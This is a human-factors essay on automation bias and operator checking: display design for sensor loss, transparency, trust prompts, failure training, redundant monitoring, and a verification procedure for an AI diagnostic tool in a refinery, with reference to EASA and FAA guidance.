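When an aid loses a sensor, its output should look different. Otherwise the operator has to notice the fault somewhere else, remember it and connect it to the main display. The Royal Majesty's officers could have noticed the fault from two letters on a small screen, but the ship's position looked normal everywhere else. Gettysburg's crew had the same problem with missing identification friend or foe replies.

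A better track display would distinguish a contact that did not reply from one the system could not query. On a chart, the ship's symbol could become hollow when satellite signals are lost, with a circle around it showing how far the ship might have drifted. If the designers allowed for a drift of half a knot, the circle would have a radius of 5 miles after 10 hours and about 17 miles after the Royal Majesty's 33 and a half hours. An officer could then see when the possible positions included a shoal. The change should stay on the display as long as the fault lasts, because someone who isn't listening will miss a brief chirp.

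Every machine that uses the data also has to act on the warning, but the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not. If software combines five inputs into one label, losing one input may leave the label reliable or make it almost useless, so designers have to work out how each loss affects the label.

The fading symbol in the Canadian project provides some support for this approach, because it showed that people can use a change in an output's appearance. But participants were responding to different levels of reliability, which is easier than noticing one unexpected sensor failure after months of normal work. A more relevant test would remove an input during a long, uneventful simulator session and measure how soon crews noticed, what they stopped depending on and whether they found another source.

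Displays also need to make operating modes clear, because a machine can have good data and still not be doing what the crew expect. If a display showed "speed not controlled" instead of the name of an autothrottle mode, the pilot would not have to remember what the mode does not control.

A sensor-health display can detect only the faults its designers built it to detect. At Texas City, the level transmitter kept sending a believable reading, so a display that checked only for a lost signal would have marked it as healthy. A false satellite signal can look healthy too. Operators may trust a wrong reading more because of a green light beside it, so the light's label should state what the system has tested. "Signal received" is more accurate than "position good" when no second source has confirmed the position.

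### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divide transparency into three levels, based on what a person needs in order to understand an automated agent. For a ship's collision-avoidance system, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current goal and action | "Turning 20 degrees right to avoid the tanker" |
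| 2 | Its reasoning and constraints | "The tanker is crossing from the right, so this ship must give way" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "The ships will pass 1 mile apart, give or take 0.3 miles" |

Each level gives an officer a different way to catch a mistake. The first would show a turn in the wrong direction. The second would show that the system had misread the situation, for instance by treating an overtaking ship as a crossing one. With the third, the officer could later compare the predicted distance with the actual one.

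Zhang and colleagues propose ship displays of this kind, including measures of collision risk on the chart and a way to trace each recommendation to the rule behind it. Showing the rule helps an officer recognize when the system has applied the wrong one. It helps less when the system has the other ship's position wrong, because the explanation will be based on the same error.

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, distinguishes errors caused by an unpredictable environment from errors in the aid's calculation. Raw data can reveal a calculation error because the data and the aid's result will disagree, but they are little help when the data themselves point to the wrong answer.

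### Better decisions or just more agreement

A more transparent display can raise accuracy even if it makes people worse at catching errors. Suppose an aid gives right advice in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator accepts 80% of its advice without being able to tell which is wrong. On average, the operator accepts 64 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions. A new display leads the operator to accept 95% of the advice. The total rises to 77, but the operator now rejects only one of the 20 wrong answers. This is another reason to count agreement with right and wrong advice separately.

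A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, as reported by Short, separated routine trials from those in which automation failed. The figures below are effect sizes for adding or increasing transparency. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Routine trials | Trials with an automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.22 | +0.92 |
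| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors whether the automation worked or failed, but the reduction was less than half as large when it failed. Trust and dependence rose more in the failure trials. If dependence meant accepting wrong advice, it would be strange for it to rise while errors fell. The figures may come from different studies, or some researchers may have measured dependence over a whole session. The reduction in errors is encouraging, but the increase in dependence is not evidence of better calibration.

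Short also describes an uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024), in which the aid's advice was either 65% or 90% reliable. More transparency improved accuracy and made people less likely to reject good advice when the aid was 65% reliable, but not when it was 90% reliable. It also made trust ratings differ less between the two versions of the aid, even though participants' decisions were better. They may have been willing to trust the less reliable aid because they could see when to overrule it.

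A literature review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency generally improved performance, but that adding more did not guarantee further gains. Accuracy did not improve in five studies listed by Short, although no study in the review reported a statistically significant fall.

Operators have to read whatever a designer adds to a display, which takes time and can add to their workload. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Greater transparency improved their accuracy, decision time, perceived workload and trust. A good explanation can save the time a person would otherwise spend working out the reasons for the advice. But an explanation that takes 4 seconds to read would use up most of the time a pilot has to begin responding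 to a resolution advisory.

### Prompts about misplaced trust

Instead of showing information all the time, a system can warn people only when they seem to be trusting it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada tested this in their drone task. At each checkpoint, people chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. The researchers defined overtrust as choosing the automation because it seems better than oneself when it is actually worse:

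P(trust) > P(self-estimate) and P(manual) > P(automatic)

The first comparison is between how often the person expects the drone to be right and how often they expect to be right themselves. The researchers inferred this from the person's choice. The second comparison is between how often the drone and the person are actually right. A prompt could appear when someone chose the automation in bad weather after making the same mistake at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

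Of the 194 people who took part online, 116 got far enough to be included. Some received no prompt, and the others received a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea," which worked best.

| Result in bad weather | No prompt | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections done by hand | 22% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (0 is guessing) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
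| Correct inspections | 60% | 72% |

The five groups differed significantly in manual inspection and sensitivity, but not in accuracy (p = 0.18). People were right about 86% of the time when they inspected by hand, compared with 50% for the drone. At those rates, doing 63% of the inspections by hand should give an accuracy of about 73%, almost exactly what the group achieved. The prompt apparently helped by getting people to inspect by hand more often, and there was no sign that they had learned which of the drone's answers to reject.

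The Western Australian researchers also gave some participants feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency.

Neither study found a significant gain in accuracy, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The tasks also differed. In the drone experiment, the automation was worse than manual inspection throughout the storm, so a single prompt gave people a reason to change method for several checkpoints. Participants in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* had to judge each piece of advice, and a general instruction to be careful did not help them identify which advice was wrong. That instruction resembled Skitka's "Verify" message, which did not significantly reduce commission errors either.

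Okamura and Yamada's method also needs a good estimate of when people will do better than the automation. They could control this in a simulation, but a real system would have to detect that its own reliability had fallen. If it can, it could often withhold its advice or hand over the task without waiting for the operator to make the wrong choice twice. A prompt makes more sense when the automation is worse than the operator on average but still useful in some cases.

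### The Army's test of transparency and handoff

A November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory advises showing pilots less during demanding work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did the same four kinds of task as in the study by Ranes and colleagues. Automation took over tasks when an aviator's estimated workload was high and returned them when it was low. In half of the ten-minute sessions, a panel showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a transfer. The researchers also varied whether the automation transferred tasks by itself or suggested a transfer and let the aviator decide.

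According to the summary, the panel increased workload and harmed multitasking, and aviators did best without it when they made the decision. The researchers' own averages suggest a different conclusion. Higher scores in the table are better, except for workload.

| Measure | No panel, automation decides | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, automation decides | Panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
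| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| System monitoring | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The researchers reversed the signs of the first two measures so that higher numbers would mean more workload. Restoring the original signs shows that aviators were better at multitasking, monitoring and predicting what would happen next when they had the panel, but understood the current situation somewhat less well. Their workload ratings hardly changed. Either the table or the summary must be wrong about the direction of several effects, so the study is a poor basis for removing information from a cockpit.

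The evidence on handoffs is clearer. When aviators decided on handoffs themselves, they understood the situation better, and their scores on the communications task rose from 48 to 62 without the panel and from 41 to 77 with it. However, they were worse at perceiving immediate details, such as which lights were on. Vogl and colleagues also conclude that letting aviators decide increased trust, but the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. They base this conclusion mainly on aviators looking less at automated tasks, which could also be a sign of complacency. The experiment did not test whether aviators noticed when the automation was wrong.

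### Which displays suit which setting

| Setting | Change to favour | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying targets on foot | Reliability shown as part of the identification | Moderate, from simulations |
| Supervising uncrewed vehicles | Reasons and raw data that people can compare with the advice | Moderate for accuracy, weaker for catching wrong advice |
| Industrial control rooms | Graded alarms where operators cannot check them all | Moderate in laboratory tasks, but needs testing with plant operators |
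| Ships and air-defence displays | A visible change when an input is lost | Strong reasons from accidents, with indirect experimental support |
| Aircraft | Updated confidence for advice that pilots have time to assess, and handoffs they can confirm | Some support from pilots in simulators |

Prompts about trust are harder to recommend for any of these settings. The best result came from members of the public using a drone, and it depended on the system having information that its user would do better with manual control.

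The case for marking lost inputs is stronger than the experimental evidence alone suggests, because software often already detects missing inputs and showing them need not take any of the operator's time while everything works. The display still needs simulator tests, because a mark that appears for every brief interruption would soon become another nuisance alarm.

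## Training, procedures and crewing

A good display can show operators that an aid is less reliable than usual, but they still have to check the aid. Organisations can encourage checking through training, crewing and procedures. The cheapest measure is to tell operators that the automation sometimes fails, but letting them see it fail has worked better in experiments.

### Meeting failures in training

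In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people supervised the simulated life-support system described earlier. Everyone knew that the diagnostic aid could make mistakes, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

Even so, Manzey and colleagues found that 21% of the participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, most of them without checking it fully. Two faults can share most of their symptoms, so someone who opens three of the four relevant readings may miss the only one that contradicts the aid.

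A single failure can have a lasting effect on how people check automation. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report on the 88 students whose memory test is described in the discussion of decision aids. Half of the students had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Eleven students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, and only two of them were from that half.

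In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. This difference lasted for the whole two hours, although trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. An instructor who measured only trust would have thought the lesson had worn off. The experiment can't show how often operators need a refresher, because the sessions lasted only two hours and months usually pass between training courses.

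### Why one failure does not prepare people for another

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether the benefit carries over to a different kind of failure. They warned all participants, again engineering students, to check the aid. For one group, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told those students afterwards which faults they had missed.

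In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had met silent failures in training, 2 of 11 (18%) missed that fault, compared with 8 of 10 (80%) of those who had only heard about them. When the aid failed to report another fault a little later, the groups did about equally well, so the second group seems to have learned from one failure during the test what the first had learned in training.

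The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it. The two groups did about equally badly, even though the aid had already missed two faults during the test. Over the first nine faults, both groups had opened only about 60% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis. Students had learned to watch for faults that the aid missed, but they still did not check its diagnoses.

Together with the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, this gives a consistent pattern.

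| Failure met in training | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The aid reports nothing | Increases | No clear change |
| The aid gives a wrong diagnosis | No clear change | Increases |

Bahner and colleagues see this as high functional specificity, because students kept separate levels of trust for the aid's two functions. This is usually desirable, but it means a course has to include a failure of each function operators depend on. For example, a ship's officer who has practised losing the satellite signal may still be unprepared for a signal that slowly drifts.

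Training with failures can also make operators too suspicious of automation. An aid that fails on two of ten practice faults may fail on one in 1,000 at work, and an operator who expects the practice rate will waste a lot of time checking it. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling operators the real failure rate and explaining which conditions make a failure more likely.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still followed wrong advice. But the right kind of training greatly reduced the number who did, so the results are no reason to give up on training.

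### Keeping manual skill

An operator who notices that the automation has failed may then have to do the job by hand. The best evidence on whether professionals lose this ability comes from airline pilots, and it suggests that different parts of the skill decline at different rates.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising an instrument failure.

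In 2016, Haslbeck and Hörmann found a clearer loss of handling skill. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand, without the usual guidance cues. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Because the pilots already worked in different fleets, other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But lack of practice is a plausible cause, since a long-haul pilot who makes three landings a month and flies the last five minutes of each by hand gets only 15 minutes of practice in that time.

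These studies support giving pilots both regular hand-flying and sessions in which they work out where they are and what comes next without the automation. Following computed guidance with the autopilot off practises manual control much more than judgement.

US rules require airline pilots to train in some manual flying, including slow flight, departures and arrivals flown by hand, and flight without reliable airspeed. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) also recommends that airlines train pilots in manual flight, automation management and monitoring, and give them opportunities to fly by hand in suitable conditions. The circular is not binding, so how much hand-flying practice pilots get depends on the airline. Quiet airspace in good weather suits this practice because the other pilot has time to monitor.

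### When a second person checks less

Many organisations add a second person to guard against error. If one person misses 20% of errors and a second, working independently, also misses 20%, only 4% get past both. In experiments, pairs often catch fewer errors than this calculation predicts.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews. The crews were no better at catching events that an automated aid failed to report, or at rejecting its wrong advice. Across both conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 unreported events and followed 3.25 of the 6 wrong directives. If two people made errors independently at those rates, and a crew erred only when both members did, the crew would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong directives.

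The co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to do. Only the pilot could respond to events, so a co-pilot who noticed an error had to speak up and persuade the pilot. The researchers did not record what each person looked at, so it is unclear whether co-pilots failed to look or saw the error and said nothing.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly. Their 36 participants did three tasks modelled on work in a chemical plant's control room. In one task, they checked an automated process, and each check took two mouse clicks to reveal the underlying readings. Some participants worked alone, while others knew that a partner was checking the same process and that the researchers would assess only the team's performance. Partners could not see each other's screens or talk.

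| | Full checks out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners together, counting each case once | 125 |
| Two people, if each checked as often as someone working alone | About 137 |

The last figure is a calculation that assumes the two people choose independently which cases to check. People with a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more.

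Cymek and colleagues conclude that reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing, can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. On average, however, the pairs achieved about half of the expected gain, although the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest benefit. Two people do seem to have given much less than double the protection, and they required twice the staff.

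The later experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included automation failures for participants to detect. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team assessment found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. The experiments also tested a remedy, in which people sharing the monitoring expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

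Laboratory experiments may understate the problem. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, an article on a related experiment, cites the psychologist Dietlind Cymek's view that researchers need to test these effects with skilled workers in real workplaces. Laboratory participants know they are being watched, while workers on a long routine shift may get little feedback. But professionals have more reason to care about the result, so the effect at work could be smaller or larger.

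### Making a second check independent

Although the partners in these experiments worked separately, knowing about each other was enough to change how much they checked. Requiring a second person to sign off is therefore not enough to ensure a useful second check.

When two people check the same work, the second should look at the evidence before hearing the first person's answer. Suppose the first person catches 80 of 100 errors. If the second person checks everything independently and catches 80% of the remaining errors, 4 are left. If the second person accepts the first person's answer without checking in half of the cases, 12 are left.

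The wording of a question can affect whether the answer reveals a mistake. The master of the Royal Majesty asked the chief officer whether he had detected the buoy, and the chief officer said yes because he had seen a radar target. If the master had asked what he saw and how he identified it, the chief officer would have found it harder to answer without revealing that nobody had seen the buoy. Better still, the master could have looked for himself or compared the position with Loran-C.

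When two people check the same reading, each needs a separate record of what they checked so that a supervisor can give individual feedback. If both sign under a single reading, the form doesn't show whether the second person looked. Two readings, each with a time and a source, are better evidence, though one person can still copy the other's numbers.

### Accountability before and after the event

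Expecting individual feedback, a form of accountability, restored checking in the monitoring experiments. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots, perhaps because the pilots were already used to answering for their decisions.

Automation bias may depend on what people are held accountable for. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A company that tells operators they are responsible for safety but reviews only their speed is unlikely to get the same benefit. It would do better to review a sample of decisions, including ones that turned out well, and ask what evidence the operator used.

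Blame after an accident comes too late to affect the decision, and the people assigning it already know which output was wrong. It may make other operators more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide mistakes and faults that colleagues need to know about. To limit this problem, European aviation law protects people who report honest mistakes, while still allowing action for gross negligence or wilful violations. Accountability is more useful when operators know beforehand what they must check and can report a fault without getting into trouble.

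### A procedure for one output

Suppose a refinery uses a diagnostic tool built on a language model, and the tool displays this message: "The outlet of vessel 4 is blocked. Open the bypass." At the present feed rate, the vessel would fill in 40 minutes if nothing were leaving it. Stopping the feed takes 10 minutes, so the crew have at most 30 minutes to decide. An operator outside needs 6 minutes to reach a mechanical flow gauge on the outlet pipe.

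| Step | Instruction for this output | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Name the independent source | Read the mechanical gauge, which does not send data to the tool. The outside operator reports the flow before hearing the diagnosis. | Accidents for the separate source, experiments for the order |
| Set the time allowed | Finish the check within 15 minutes. If there is no clear answer by then, stop the feed. | Experiments on time pressure, with accidents showing how late people can act |
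| State who may refuse | Either operator may refuse to open the bypass and may stop the feed without asking a supervisor. | Accident findings |
| Record faults at handover | List each faulty instrument, when it failed and which outputs use it. The incoming operator reads the list back. | Accident findings |
| Mark AI-derived content | Label the diagnosis "AI-generated, unchecked" until someone adds the gauge reading, time and their name. Keep the label on any copy. | One reported near miss |

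The 15-minute limit leaves a margin in case the feed meter is wrong or the outside operator is delayed. The crew should not calculate the limit from a level reading that may be faulty, as the one at Texas City was. Stopping the feed is the default because it gives the crew more time whether or not the diagnosis is right. On another plant, a sudden stop might be more dangerous than continuing, and engineers would have to choose a different default.

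The case for letting either operator refuse comes mainly from events such as the Gettysburg shootdown, in which investigators found too little forceful backup. Accepting and rejecting the diagnosis should take the same amount of paperwork.

The Gettysburg case also supports the handover step, because the people on watch did not know that the identification friend or foe system was down. So does Texas City, where other staff had reported the inaccurate transmitter but the people running the startup did not know about it. Operators obviously can't allow for a fault they have never heard of, but an experiment could test whether reading the list back helps them remember what is on it.

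Marking AI-derived content has the weakest direct evidence. The case of the Chinese ship's cargo depends on anonymous sources, and nobody knows whether a label would have stopped the report from spreading. Operators may also stop noticing a label that appears on everything, so a label will help more if it changes when someone completes the check.

If the tool produces 20 diagnoses in a shift, checking them all this way would take the outside operator two hours, so the plant should reserve the full procedure for outputs that could lead to serious harm. Before adopting the procedure, managers could run simulator drills in which the tool gives some wrong diagnoses and fails to report some faults, and record whether crews complete the check in time.

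### What aviation guidance on AI asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on how people should work with AI in aviation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates systems that assist a person from those that share the work or act with less supervision. EASA asks developers to give users explanations suited to their task and to warn them when the system is operating in unsafe conditions. Training should cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or leaves the conditions it was designed for. EASA also asks developers to assess whether users could lose skills and to address that risk through training.

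In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers human factors and software assurance, and connects aviation rules to the EU's general AI law.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) focuses on how to show that AI software is safe. One of its principles is not to treat AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who build and use it. This principle is also useful for crewing. An airline that counted an AI monitor as the second person in a two-person check would have to show that the monitor's evidence was separate from the pilot's, and the remaining pilot might check less because of the monitor.

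EASA's request for training on low confidence covers failures that the AI system can detect. The students who followed wrong diagnoses got no low-confidence warning, so an airline should also let pilots practise with a system that gives wrong answers with high confidence.
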